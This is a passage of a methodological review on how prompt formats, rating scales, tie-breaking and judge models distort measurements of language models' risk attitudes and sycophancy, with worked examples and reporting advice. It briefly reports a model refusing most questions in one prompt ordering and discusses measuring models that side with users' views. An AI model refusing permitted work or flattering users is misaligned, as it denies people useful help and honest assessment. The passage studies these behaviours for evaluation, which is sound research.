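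The list of sure amounts can also make a model appear to have a risk attitude. If a model switches from the gamble to the sure amount at a random point, its average switching point is the middle of the list. For a gamble with an expected value of $50, a list from $40 to $80 gives an average of $60, which makes the model look risk-seeking. A list from $20 to $60 gives an average of $40, which makes it look risk-averse.

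Gambles with different spreads cause a related problem when evaluators average results. A gamble between $85 and $115 has a certainty equivalent of at least $85, so measured risk aversion can be at most 15% of expected value. For a gamble between $0 and $200, it can reach 100%. Mikaelson and colleagues therefore measure where the certainty equivalent falls between the two outcomes, with 0.5 meaning risk-neutral. Certainty equivalents of $92.50 for the first gamble and $50 for the second both score 0.25, although they are 7.5% and 50% below expected value, respectively.

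### Breaking ties

A risk-neutral model is indifferent between a gamble and a sure sum equal to the gamble's expected value, but a forced choice requires it to pick one. If it always picks the sure sum, it looks risk-averse. In Mikaelson and colleagues' token test, where the gamble is worth 10 on average and the sure amounts rise in steps of one, such a model can score about 9.5. It would score about 10.5 if it always picked the gamble when the two were equal, and 10 if it picked each half the time.

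Several models had a certainty equivalent of exactly 9.50, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash when they decided for themselves. The 95% interval ran from 9.02 to 9.98. Because this excludes 10, an evaluator who tested for a difference from 10 would have found statistically significant risk aversion in models that may only have been breaking ties. Mikaelson and colleagues avoid this mistake by treating 9.5 as neutral.

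Language models often choose a sure amount over a gamble with the same expected value. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg had nine chat models choose between sure amounts and gambles. When the expected values were equal, eight of the models took the gamble 10.8–38.1% of the time, and the ninth, GPT-4o mini, took it 56.6% of the time. A small dislike of risk and a habit of choosing the sure option would both produce these figures, so equal-value choices alone can't distinguish between them.

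Smaller steps between the sure amounts limit the error that the treatment of ties can introduce. In a separate test with dollar amounts, Mikaelson and colleagues spaced the sure amounts 2.5% of the expected value apart, so the treatment of ties could move the certainty equivalent by only about 1.25% in either direction.

### One choice or a whole list

Researchers often show all the sure amounts together and ask for a choice in each row, usually assuming that people choose in each row as they would if it were the only question. *Why Choice Lists Increase Risk Taking* (Freeman and Mayraz, 2018) tested this assumption in a large experiment and consistently found more risk taking when a choice was part of a list than when it stood alone. *Eliciting Risk Preferences Using Choice Lists* (Freeman, Halevy and Kneeland) found the same among online workers choosing between a lottery and a sure payment.

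The way experimenters pay participants may explain part of the difference, and Freeman and colleagues suggest an explanation of this kind. Experimenters usually pay for one randomly chosen row, so in a list of 20 rows, someone who picks a "sure" $10 in one row has only a 1 in 20 chance of being paid for that row. Because the $10 is no longer certain, people who place a special value on certainty have less reason to choose it. But Freeman and Mayraz found that the difference remained when participants knew in advance which choice would count, so random payment can't be the whole cause.

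Lists moved some language models in the same direction, even without payment. Mikaelson and colleagues found that the early OpenAI models they tested were risk-averse when shown one sure amount at a time, but closer to risk-neutral when shown all eleven together or when they wrote out their reasoning. The researchers suggest that both formats made expected values easier to calculate and compare. An evaluator who asked these models for a bare answer to one choice at a time would have reported more risk aversion than one who used either of the other formats.

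### Questionnaires and gambling tasks

Of the 29 instruments Meyer and colleagues tested, 24 measured attitudes to risk. These included both questionnaires, made up of statements about oneself, and tasks such as choosing between lotteries. The tasks might seem safer than the questionnaires, since they record what a model chooses instead of how it describes itself.

A gambling task has reverse-keyed items if the risky option is sometimes A and sometimes B. Suppose a model chooses B 80% of the time whatever the options are. It takes 80% of gambles and looks risk-seeking if B is always the gamble, but takes 20% and looks risk-averse if A is always the gamble. If the gamble is A in half the items and B in the other half, the model takes 50% of gambles. This isn't evidence of risk neutrality, because the model would take half the gambles however large the guaranteed amount was.

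As more items were reversed, apparent reliability fell much more steadily in models than in people, and the behavioural tasks did no better than the questionnaires. On one behavioural task, Cronbach's alpha fell to −0.52. Bias alone can make alpha negative, because a balanced task has slightly more pairs of items keyed in opposite directions than in the same direction.

The pattern held in all ten combinations of prompt and readout that Meyer and colleagues tried, with correlations between reliability and the proportion of reversed items ranging from −0.83 to −0.95. Bias was larger on the risk instruments than on the personality ones (0.51 against 0.30, on an index where the average person scores 0.09 across both kinds). The researchers suggest that training data may contain more about personality tests than about risk tests.

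The comparison with people is weaker for one task, the lotteries. The researchers who tested people randomised the order of the options, while Meyer and colleagues kept it fixed for the models. A preference for one position could therefore average out in the human data but not in the models'.

These results are a good reason to distrust rankings of models by risk score when the instrument isn't balanced. As with the personality results, they don't show that individual models lack a disposition toward risk. If every model consistently chose the option with the higher expected value, the models would still differ mainly in bias.

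### Ratings of gains and losses

Marks and Vollberg's study also contains a case that remains unresolved. They asked models how they would feel about winning or losing amounts from £0.20 to £12, on a scale from −50 (very unhappy) to +50 (very happy), and fitted the curve

rating = *β* × amount^*ρ*

If *ρ* is 1, the curve is a straight line, so doubling the money doubles the rating. If *ρ* is close to 0, the rating hardly changes with the amount. The table, calculated from the fitted curves, shows how GPT-5 nano's ratings of gains depended on what else was in the prompt.

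| Prompt | *ρ* | Rating of £1 | Rating of £12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One amount | 0.16 | 27 | 40 |
| One amount, with earlier questions and answers in view | 0.34 | 21 | 48 |
| All amounts together | 0.98 | 1.6 | 18 |

Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, the other model tested in all three conditions, followed the same pattern. All nine chat models produced sharply curved ratings when shown one amount at a time.

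The difference is large enough to reverse a conclusion about risk. If GPT-5 nano's single ratings were its utilities, a 50% chance of £12 would be worth about 16 pence to it, which is extreme risk aversion. Its joint ratings imply about £5.92, close to the expected value of £6. The model's choices fit the joint ratings much better. GPT-5 nano was one of five models that took the gamble at least 94% of the time when the gamble had the higher expected value and at most 10% of the time when it had the lower. Marks and Vollberg point out that a choice always puts two outcomes side by side, as joint ratings do.

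The paper gives several reasons to doubt that the bounded scale produced the curves. The curvature appeared again when the amounts were percentage changes in a share price, but this is weak evidence because that test used the same scale. The curves also became straighter when the models could see their earlier answers, although the models still gave one rating at a time on the same scale. This is a better argument because it shows that the scale alone doesn't produce the curves.

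The scale could still produce this pattern when the model has no other amount for comparison. A prompt that shows only "£12" doesn't indicate whether the next one will offer £5 or £5 million. Any rule that fits all possible amounts into 50 points has to give some different amounts nearly the same rating, and the models may have done this with small amounts. Marks and Vollberg suggest a wider scale or one whose ends correspond to stated outcomes, but they tested neither.

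Their remaining argument is that a symmetrical scale can't explain why most models rated gains more intensely than equal losses. However, a tendency to give high numbers could explain it. Gemini 3 Flash rated small gains 38 on average and small losses −9.5, while large gains averaged 50 and large losses about −26. Suppose the model treated gains and losses symmetrically, at 24 points for small amounts and 40 for large ones, but added 14 points to every rating. It would rate small gains 38 and small losses −10. It would rate large losses −26 and large gains 50, because the scale stops there. The fitted curves have no term for this tendency, so it would appear as a stronger response to gains.

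A constant lean fits some other models less well. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the gap between the fitted ratings of gains and losses shrinks from about 8 points at £1 to about 3 at £12. Reversing the scale, so that −50 means very happy, would help show how much of the difference comes from the numbers on the scale and how much from the gains themselves.

The straight lines may be artefacts too. In 25 of its 30 joint runs, GPT-5 nano returned the amounts as its ratings, such as +12 for winning £12. Marks and Vollberg count these as legitimate ratings, but copying the numbers would produce a straight line however the model viewed the outcomes. Kimi K2.5's fitted curve gives the largest gain in the list, £12, a rating of 50. If the model stretches its ratings to fill the scale, adding a gain of £120 to the list would lower the rating of £12. The study is therefore strong evidence that the format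 changes the curve, but not that either curve is the model's real valuation.

### Estimating preference and error together

A model that sometimes rejects a good gamble may dislike risk or may just choose inconsistently. Evaluators can separate the two by varying the sure amount, *x*, and estimating the certainty equivalent (CE) and the size of the choice error, *s*, together:

P(gamble) = 1 / (1 + exp((*x* − CE) / *s*))

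Suppose a gamble has an expected value of 10 tokens and a model takes it over a sure 8 only 60% of the time. One choice can't show why, but a second sure amount separates the explanations:

| Explanation | CE | *s* | Takes gamble over 8 | Takes gamble over 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral with large errors | 10 | 4.9 | 60% | 40% |
| Risk-averse with small errors | 8.4 | 1 | 60% | 3% |

The method assumes that errors favour neither option. If the sure amount is always option A and the model leans towards A by 0.5 in log-odds, the estimated certainty equivalent falls by 0.5*s*. That is about 2.5 tokens for the first model and 0.5 for the second. The same lean therefore distorts the estimate more when a model's choices are less consistent, and it may be hard to detect when they are very consistent.

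Marks and Vollberg used a similar method to estimate loss aversion, written *λ*, the weight of a loss relative to an equal gain. Estimates for people are around 2. The models' estimates ranged from 0.88 to 1.59, so their choices showed little loss aversion. Llama 4 Maverick had the highest estimate, but none of the formulas based on money fitted its choices well, so its *λ* means little.

Perfectly consistent choices create a different problem. In the share-price test, GPT-5 nano always took the option with the higher expected value and always declined in the 184 of 1,350 choices where the possible gain equalled the possible loss. The fit gave *λ* = 1.106, with a p-value below 0.001, but any value slightly above 1 would predict the same decision on every tie. Marks and Vollberg therefore don't interpret *λ* when their fitted formula predicts at least 98% of choices.

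Whether people appear risk averse also depends on the utility curve the researcher assumes. *A Non-Parametric Test of Risk Aversion* (2023) re-examines a popular task by Holt and Laury, in which people choose repeatedly between a safer and a riskier lottery. Researchers usually interpret the point where a person switches between the two by assuming that one number describes that person's attitude to risk at every level of wealth. According to the paper, this assumption raises the share of "risk averse" choices from 30% to almost 70%. Some of the people it labels risk averse could be avoiding the worst prize while seeking risk for the best one. Mikaelson and colleagues don't need this assumption, because they report a certainty equivalent for each gamble without fitting a utility curve.

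*Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues, 2026) uses the same reasoning to reconsider an old finding about people. In most experiments, people favour the safer option more often when they choose directly than when they state what each option is worth. Many psychologists concluded that people construct their preferences on the spot and have no stable ones.

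Stable preferences can produce this gap if one method is noisier than the other. Suppose 60% of people slightly prefer the safer option and 40% strongly prefer the riskier one. If everyone follows their preference in a direct choice, 60% choose the safer option. If people make larger errors when stating values, the first group might give the safer option the higher value only 55% of the time, while the second group never does. The safer option then gets the higher stated value only 33% of the time.

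O'Donoghue and colleagues examined 747 experiments. In about 70–80% of them, direct choices looked more risk-averse than valuations, but 80–90% of the results were statistically compatible with stable preferences. However, this test can miss real instability. In the 424 experiments that collected choices and valuations from the same people, they could estimate preferences and errors together. They divided these data into 84 groups and rejected stable preferences in about 80% of the groups.

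Choices were more risk-averse than valuations in about half the groups and less risk-averse in the other half. Choices tended to look more risk-averse than valuations when the gamble had two outcomes, and less risk-averse when it had three. The estimates assume that errors are bell-shaped and equally likely in either direction, so a rejection may mean that this assumption is wrong. By the same reasoning, a gap between a language model's answers in two formats is weak evidence of unstable preferences until the evaluator has estimated the errors in each format.

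### How stable models' risk attitudes are

Early research on models' attitudes to risk, such as *LLM economicus?* by Ross, Kim and Lo (2024), mostly used hypothetical choices about money and tested models that are now several generations old. Mikaelson and colleagues' benchmark, published in November 2026, covers newer models and more kinds of decisions. It presents each choice with the options in both orders.

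The format hardly mattered for three of the four frontier models in the stability test. Neither reordering the options nor showing the sure amounts together instead of separately changed the certainty equivalents of GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash or Grok 4.6. Changing the response form (multiple choice, a structured data format or free text) moved GPT-5.6 by 0.185 tokens and the other two by at most 0.022. The researchers also tried 37 rewrites of the prompt and 31 added sentences, such as a claim that most people choose the certain amount. These had almost no effect on the three models, though the published figures leave out the fifth of the results that varied most. Claude Opus 5 was less stable, shifting by 0.95 tokens when the options were reordered.

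Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that the stable models calculate each option's expected value and choose the larger one, which gives the same answer however the question is worded. If so, the stability is real, but it comes from a rule for numerical gambles and may not reflect a general attitude to risk.

The models' answers were more risk-averse at larger stakes. As the expected value of a dollar gamble rose from $10 to $10 million, the shortfall of the certainty equivalent below the expected value grew from zero to about 8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, from about 5% to 15% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5, and from 10% to 24% for Claude Sonnet 5. The prompt stated the expected value, so the models did not have to calculate it. The sure amounts were the same multiples of the expected value at every level, so neither the ends of the list nor ties can explain the trend.

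With Mikaelson and colleagues' dollar prompt, Llama 4 Maverick stayed within 4% of neutral at every level, yet in Marks and Vollberg's test it took the gamble only 31.9% of the time when the gamble had the higher expected value. The dollar prompt gave the expected value and asked for reasoning, while Marks and Vollberg's prompt omitted it and told the model to reply with just its choice. Many of Marks and Vollberg's gambles also involved losses. Any of these differences could have made the same model look neutral in one test and cautious in the other.

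Some models also chose differently depending on who would benefit. For a gamble worth 10 tokens on average, Moonshot's Kimi K3 had a certainty equivalent of 9.60 when choosing for itself and 7.76 when choosing for a human. For Claude Opus 5, the figures were 9.10 and 7.98. The gamble, the sure amounts and the answer format were the same in both conditions, so a fixed lean towards one answer is unlikely to explain the difference. GPT-5.6 Sol's choices did not depend on the beneficiary.

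In realistic scenarios, most models stayed close to neutral, but Claude Opus 5 was strongly risk-averse in six of thirteen. In one of them, an AI system could either make a guaranteed number of every 100 decisions without human review or take a gamble with equal chances of 80 or 10. Opus 5 preferred a guaranteed 14 to the gamble, which averages 45, and wrote that it did not value independent decisions for their own sake. If that explanation is accurate, the choice reflects how much the model values autonomy rather than its attitude to risk. Mikaelson and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't separate the two.

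Refusals can undo the benefit of balancing the order of the options. The newer Claude Opus 5.5 refused so many questions that the researchers left it out of their main analysis. In the autonomy scenario, it refused 89% of the time when the prompt described the gamble first and 1% of the time when the sure option came first. If an evaluator used equal numbers of both prompts and scored only the answers, about 90% of those answers would come from prompts with the sure option first.

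## Testing for artefacts and designing evaluations that avoid them

An evaluator who suspects that a format has produced a bias can change one part of the format at a time and see whether the score moves. Each change rules out only some explanations. The easiest test requires no model and comes before any of these changes.

### Scoring a simulated respondent

The evaluator writes a short program that answers the questions by a known rule, then scores its answers the same way as a model's. One version gives a neutral or perfectly calibrated answer plus random error. Another has a fixed lean, such as adding a point to every rating or choosing B 60% of the time. Neither has the disposition under investigation, so any bias in its score comes from the format or the scoring.

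Suppose a model gets 58% of two-option questions right and states an average confidence of 72% on a scale from 50% to 100%, which makes it 14 points overconfident. The evaluator simulates a respondent that has a 58% chance of being right on every question and knows it, but states its confidence with errors that have a standard deviation of 12 points. Its stated confidence averages about 60% with clipping and 63% with truncation, so it looks 2 or 5 points overconfident. Errors of this size therefore can't produce the model's 14-point overconfidence.

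Subtracting the simulated score from the model's score can overcorrect. A model that averages 72% is so far from the lower end of the scale that clipping raises its average by only about 0.1 points. Subtracting 2 points would therefore remove some of the real bias.

If the simulated respondent reaches the model's score, the format alone can explain the result. The model may still have a disposition, because a disposition could produce the same score.

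### Reversing the question or the scale

Reversing a question helps separate a stance from a tendency to give one answer. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) asked 16 models whether an action was wise, then tried three reversed wordings, such as whether it was unwise or a mistake. Five models answered "yes" to "wise" on 19–36% of questions and "yes" to the reversed wordings on 75–90%, so their caution was a stance. In four other models, the apparent stance changed to its opposite under all three reversed wordings, which suggests a preference for the word "no". However, the reversed wordings gave noisier answers, and the study kept the original wording for its main results.

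Evaluators can also reverse a rating scale without rewriting the question. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, had seven models grade texts on the usual scale, where the highest number means excellent, and on a reversed scale, where 1 means excellent. A model that follows the labels should give the same grade on both once the reversed score is converted back. Since models don't always repeat their own grades, the researchers also ran the usual scale twice:

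effect of reversal = agreement between two runs on the usual scale − agreement between the usual and reversed scales

On a benchmark of summaries, reversing the scale affected Gemma-4-31B more than GPT-5.4, but the difference is visible only after subtracting the disagreement that occurs without reversal. Gemma gave matching grades on the original and reversed scales 80.8% of the time, and GPT-5.4 did so 81.9% of the time. When the scale stayed the same, Gemma repeated its grades 97.7% of the time and GPT-5.4 only 86.2%. Reversal therefore lowered agreement by about 17 points for Gemma and about 4 for GPT-5.4. The drop exceeded 2 points in 30 of the 35 combinations of model and benchmark.

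A positive result shows that the numbers affect the grade, but the cause could be a bias towards high numbers or confusion about an unfamiliar scale. On a subset of the data, GPT-4o-mini repeated its grades 86.6% of the time on the reversed scale and 90.2% on the usual one. Grades on the two scales agreed only 65.0% of the time, so extra noise on the reversed scale explains little of the disagreement. To check for a bias towards high numbers, an evaluator can average the unconverted scores from the two scales, as with reverse-keyed items.

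### Widening or shifting the scale

If a ceiling caused the bias, extending the scale beyond the old maximum should shrink the bias and leave ratings in the middle almost unchanged. A bias that doesn't shrink is harder to interpret, because some models stretch their ratings to fill whatever range they get.

Changing a scale's range can shift ratings even when its endpoints aren't the problem. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten models rate the sentiment and toxicity of about 500 sentences each. Combining the models with four ranges and three levels of prompt detail gave 120 designs per task. They converted every rating to a scale from 1 to 7 and compared the averages with human ratings. The designs were off by only 0.11 points on average, but changing the range alone shifted the measured bias by up to 0.93 points.

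The range from −3 to 3 especially distorted toxicity ratings, which were 0.31 points too high on average. Vaugrante and Hagendorff suggest that models treat zero as "neutral" rather than as the middle of the range. A model might give a harmless sentence a 0, which converts to 4 on a scale from 1 to 7. Longer prompts that explained the scale reduced the problem.

No single range is best. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had six models and twelve people rate the same 150 items on three scales. The models and people agreed most on the 0–5 scale and least on the 0–10 scale, with 0–100 in between. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found slightly smaller errors on fine scales, at 0.44 points per sentence against 0.55 on coarse ones. Rounding may explain this difference, because their human ratings were fractional averages, and even a perfect judge restricted to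 whole numbers from 1 to 7 would miss such averages by about 0.25 points. Li and colleagues allowed fractions on every scale, and their human raters used the same scale as the models each time.

### Restoring an answer or removing a cause

Adding a "no preference" or "I don't know" option shows whether the model still expresses the bias when it can decline to choose. If the bias disappears, forcing a choice produced at least some of it. But a model can also choose the neutral option out of habit, as GPT-4o may have done with "No preference".

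Removing a suspected cause works in the same way, as in the matched control used in sycophancy tests. The comparison is less reliable when the control differs in other ways too. Gupta and colleagues recommend keeping every other feature of the prompt fixed and adding the condition missing from the original design, as they did in their audit of SycEval.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) shows how hard it can be to change only one thing in an evaluation. The study tested software that splits a question into parts, sends each part to the model separately and combines the results. This lowered the models' average score on four safety benchmarks by 7.3 percentage points. Most of the separate requests no longer included the multiple-choice options, so Gringras put the options back for 200 questions. This recovered 40–91% of the loss in four of the five models, but none of it in Llama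 4 Maverick.

The missing options are therefore a likely cause in those four models. But the repaired requests also included an instruction to consider the options, which may have contributed to the recovery.

### Asking in a second format

Gringras also asked five models the same 220 questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form. Seventy were opinion questions from a sycophancy benchmark, in which the user hints at a preferred answer. The table gives the percentage of replies that did not side with the user.

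| Model | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1 | 60.0 | +2.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42.1 | 75.0 | +32.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 32.1 | 48.6 | +16.4 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 22.1 | 53.6 | +31.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 15.0 | 29.3 | +14.3 |

Answer formats can differ in the scores they produce and in how they rank the models. Here, the average score changed from 33.7% to 53.3%, while the ranking changed less. The rank correlation between the formats is 0.8, although with only five models, a correlation at least that high would occur by chance one time in fifteen. GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6 swapped places at the top, so an evaluator looking for the least sycophantic model would choose a different one in each format.

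The formats also differed in scoring, because a program read the multiple-choice answers while another model judged the open-ended ones. A judge that was lenient on every subject can't explain the results, since scores on a test of general knowledge fell by 9.2 points in the open-ended format. But the judge had different instructions for each benchmark and may have been lenient only on sycophancy. For instance, it may have counted replies that took no side as resisting the user, and the multiple-choice version didn't offer a neutral option.

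A cleaner design would replace the option letters with their text and give both sets of replies to the same judge. Any remaining difference would then come from the models' answers and not from a change of scorer.

### When a difference is not significant

Each of these tests compares two scores, and a non-significant difference doesn't prove that the format has no effect, though evaluators often treat it as proof. Gringras found a difference of −1.0 points between formats on questions about facts such as how language models work. With only ten questions, the 95% interval ran from −16 to +15, so the data are consistent with no effect and with one almost as large as the effect on sycophancy.

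An equivalence test can provide evidence that an effect is too small to matter:

1. Before collecting data, the evaluator chooses a margin, the largest difference that would make no practical difference.
2. One test asks whether the data rule out a true difference at or below the negative margin.
3. Another test asks whether they rule out a true difference at or above the positive margin.
4. If both tests succeed at the 5% level, the evaluator concludes that the two conditions are equivalent within the margin.

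This gives the same result as checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin. The interval is 90%, not 95%, because each of the two tests is one-sided at the 5% level.

A difference can be statistically significant and still small enough to count as equivalent to zero. In the main study, Gringras used an equivalence margin of 2 points. One type of software, which lets the model reason in steps and use simple tools, lowered the average safety score by 0.8 points. This difference was significant (p = 0.017) and also equivalent to zero within the margin, so the effect was probably real but small. An effect that is equivalent to zero on average may still be larger for some models. Software that added a critic also had an average effect within the margin, but it raised Llama 4's score by 3.8 points.

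Showing that two formats are equivalent within a narrow margin takes many questions. Suppose the formats don't differ on average, but the difference varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 30 points. An evaluator then needs about 1,900 questions for an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 2 points, and about 310 for a margin of 5 points. Choosing a wide margin after seeing the data would make almost any result look equivalent.

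Gupta and colleagues support every claim of no effect with an equivalence test or a Bayes factor, which compares how well the data fit "no effect" and a specified alternative. Huang and Zhang simply call an effect "unresolved" when its interval includes zero.

### An invented evaluation from start to finish

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model rates business plans more favourably when the user likes them. The model reads 100 plans, each with a note that the user thinks the plan is good, and rates the statement "The plan is good" from 1 to 5, ten times per plan. The average is 4.1, which is 1.1 points above the midpoint of 3, so the raw bias score is 1.1.

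This score has no control and no reverse-keyed statement. The evaluator therefore repeats the test without the user's opinion, and in both conditions also asks the model to rate the statement "The plan is bad". In each condition, half the difference between the two ratings gives the model's view of the plans, and half their sum gives its lean towards high numbers.

| | "The plan is good" | "The plan is bad" | View of the plans | Lean |
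|---|---|---|---|---|
| No opinion from the user | 3.5 | 3.3 | 3.1 | 0.4 |
| User likes the plan | 4.1 | 2.9 | 3.6 | 0.5 |

Next, the evaluator simulates a respondent with no view of any plan, no interest in the user's opinion, a lean of 0.4 and random errors with a standard deviation of 1. Under the original scoring, it gets a bias score of 0.3 to 0.4, depending on whether the errors are truncated or clipped. A respondent that ignores the user could therefore produce about a third of the raw score. Under the new design, the same respondent scores zero on average.

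The corrected estimate is the change in the model's view, 3.6 − 3.1 = 0.5 points. Subtracting only the control rating of "The plan is good" would have given 0.6, because the user's opinion also increased the lean by 0.1.

To estimate the uncertainty, the evaluator computes the corrected effect separately for each plan. If these 100 effects have a standard deviation of 1.0, the standard error is 1.0/√100 = 0.1 and the 95% interval is 0.3 to 0.7. The evaluator had decided in advance that an effect below 0.2 wouldn't matter, and the whole interval is above that.

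Finally, the model writes a free assessment of each plan, and a judge that can't see the user's opinion classifies the assessment. The share of favourable assessments rises from 48% to 55% when the user likes the plan, with a 95% interval for the difference of −2 to +16 points. The difference isn't significant, but it also fails a test of equivalence to zero within 5 points, because the 90% interval runs from about −1 to +15. With 400 plans, both intervals would be half as wide, and a difference of 7 points would be significant.

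The evaluator can report that the user's approval raised the model's ratings by 0.5 points, and that the effect on free-form assessments is unresolved. The evaluator would need more evidence to call this sycophancy, because the model may have treated the user's approval as information about the plan.

### What the better designs cost

The corrected design in this example needs 4,000 ratings, while the original needed 1,000. Reversing the question, swapping two options and adding a control each double the number of requests, so doing all three requires eight times as many.

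Swapping the order of the answers can replace some repeated sampling. *GYROval* cites a comparison in which a model judged pairs of answers. At equal cost, using half of the samples for the swapped order raised agreement from 60.9% to 62.5% for GPT-4 and from 55.6% to 58.7% for ChatGPT. In another analysis it cites, increasing the number of repeats from 1 to 20 raised a reliability coefficient only from 0.347 to 0.365.

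Balanced items also need careful writing. "I avoid taking risks" is a fair opposite of "I enjoy taking risks", but "I don't enjoy taking risks" adds a negation that a model may misread, and someone indifferent to risk could agree with it. Evaluators need people to check that the items in each pair are opposites.

Reversing the response scale may avoid this work. Kim and colleagues averaged each text's grade on the usual scale with its converted grade from the reversed scale, which is the same calculation as the half-difference. This slightly improved agreement with human ratings in 13 of 14 cases, but required twice as many grades. For questionnaires, Meyer and colleagues propose reversing the scale on half the items, so that each item needs only one answer. They describe this as untested, and Kim and colleagues didn't test it, because they collected grades on both scales for every text.

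The proposal has two possible weaknesses. First, it would cancel a lean towards high numbers but not a lean towards the word "agree", because a model could favour that word on both scales. Second, a model that ignored the new labels and kept using 5 for "strongly agree" would appear to have no trait. Its high answers on one half of the items would cancel those on the other half, and the calculation would treat its trait as a lean towards high numbers.

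Token probabilities show how close a choice was without repeated sampling, and methods such as averaging over digit probabilities depend on them, but commercial providers rarely expose them, according to *GYROval*. The same limit applies to the remedy in *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Fujinuma, 2025), which compares two models from the same family to cancel their shared preference for certain scores. Some remedies need only a new prompt. For example, *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) recommends listing the scores from highest to lowest, or labelling them with letters or Roman numerals.

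Joint presentation, which shows all the items at once, makes comparison easier but can encourage the model to spread its ratings over the whole range. An evaluator can test for this by adding one extreme item and checking whether the other ratings change.

**Unbounded numbers** avoid ceilings, but they have no common unit. If one model rates an offence 50 and another rates it 5,000, the second model isn't necessarily harsher. The prompt needs an anchor, such as "If littering is 10, how serious is shoplifting?", and the evaluator should average the logarithms of the answers so that a few huge numbers don't dominate the result. Anchors can pull answers towards them, so it is worth repeating the test with a different one.

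### Free answers and the judges that score them

Free text allows every kind of reply, but evaluators must then convert the replies into data. If a judge model rates them from 1 to 5, the evaluation again has a bounded scale, now subject to the judge's errors and biases instead of the original model's. Zhang and colleagues cite several studies in which judges avoided extreme ratings. Sorting replies into categories such as "agrees", "disagrees" and "takes no side" removes the endpoints, but a judge can still favour one category.

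Simpler scoring isn't necessarily safer. Gringras found that using a program to search for typical refusal phrases would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five findings.

Vaugrante and Hagendorff cite an analysis of language-generation research in which fewer than 8% of the studies that used a language model as a judge explicitly validated it against people. Gupta and colleagues did so on a small scale, with four people labelling 48 replies without seeing the judge's verdicts. Agreement between the judge and the human majority was 0.70, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. The people agreed with each other at 0.63 on average, so the judge was about as reliable as a person on this task.

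In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues reviewed how sycophancy is measured and found that researchers did not evaluate how people perceive it. Two rating scales from 2026 begin to fill this gap, and both have been tried with human and model raters.

In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) developed eight statements about a chatbot's side of a conversation, which raters score from 1 to 5. Only two statements are reverse-keyed, and both are among the three on uncritical agreement. None of the three statements on obsequiousness or the two on excitement is reverse-keyed.

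A simulated rater that gives a 4 to every statement about every chatbot produces an overall score of 3.5, which looks mildly sycophantic. Each chatbot scores 4 for obsequiousness and excitement but only 2.7 for uncritical agreement, so it appears to flatter users while often disagreeing with them.

The real judges did not behave quite like this. Rehani and colleagues had three models rate 838 conversations with chatbots told to be either sycophantic or challenging. For the challenging chatbots, GPT-4 gave higher scores for obsequiousness than people had given in two earlier studies (2.89 against 2.17 and 2.37) and lower scores for uncritical agreement (2.26 against 2.70 and 3.01). A tendency to choose high numbers would explain both differences. But GPT-4 also gave lower scores for excitement (2.76 against 3.51 and 3.61), and the same tendency should have raised them. The people saw only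 a small selection of the conversations, which may account for some of the differences.

All three judges clearly separated the two kinds of chatbot. They also gave the sycophantic ones averages of 4.73 to 4.91, so the scale has almost no room to distinguish a very sycophantic model from an even worse one. Each judge rated each conversation only once, so the stability of the ratings is unknown.

The other scale has six statements, such as "This AI assistant over-validated my perspective." *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (Yu and Rau, 2026) counts agreement with any of the six as a sign of sycophancy, so the scale can't separate a judge's opinion from a tendency to give high ratings. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of internal consistency, was 0.94 for human raters and above 0.99 for four judge models.

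A value that high doesn't show that the judges measured sycophancy. For *k* items,

alpha = *k*/(*k* − 1) · (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score)

Suppose a judge doesn't read the replies, but rolls a die for each one and gives the resulting number to all six statements. The total is six times a single rating, so its variance is 36 times the variance of one item, while the item variances add up to 6 times the variance of one item. Alpha is then 6/5 · (1 − 6/36) = 1, the highest possible value.

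Better evidence comes from the ratings, which rose across five sets of replies written to range from critical to extremely flattering. People perceived the same progression. But the sets differed in tone as well as in how far they supported the user, so a judge that reacted only to words of praise could have put them in the same order. A stronger test would include warm replies that tell users they are wrong and cool replies that endorse a mistake. Yu and Rau found that the models' ratings differed in level from people's, and they recommend validating the ratings with people or using several judges.

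When the judges later rated replies from ten current models, each judge received all the replies at once and was told to treat every reply as if it were the only one. This instruction doesn't guarantee independent ratings. Rating a sample of the replies separately would show whether seeing the other replies had influenced the scores.

### What to report

Readers can check for most format artefacts if a report on a measured bias states the following:

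- **Response format.** This means the exact prompt, the scale and its labels, the order of the options, the sampling settings and the readout. If a model judged the replies, the report should include the judge's prompt and its agreement with people on the same replies.
- **Answer set.** The report should list the answers the model could give, state whether they included a neutral answer, "don't know" and refusal, and explain how each one counted. For token probabilities, it should give the total probability of the permitted labels before rescaling.
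- **Control rate.** For sycophancy, this is the flip rate without pushback, next to the rate with it. For ratings, it is the score of a simulated respondent or the result with the question reversed.
- **Invalid replies.** Suppose 100 of 1,000 replies are unreadable and 300 of the other 900 are flips. The reported rate is 33%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 30% to 40%. Huang and Zhang calculated limits of this kind wherever pushback changed the share of invalid replies by more than 2 points, and their main effects for restricted answers kept the same direction. Reading a sample of replies next to their scores also helps. Gringras found a scoring bug this way that had created a false gap of 48 points.
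- **Results by item uncertainty.** The report should give the effect separately for questions the model always answers the same way and for close calls, with the number of questions in each group. Readers can then estimate the effect for a different mix of questions.
- **Agreement across formats.** At least one other format should test the same claim. The report should give the change in the average score, the correlation between the models' rankings and an interval for each, and it should call a difference unresolved if the data show neither an effect nor equivalence.
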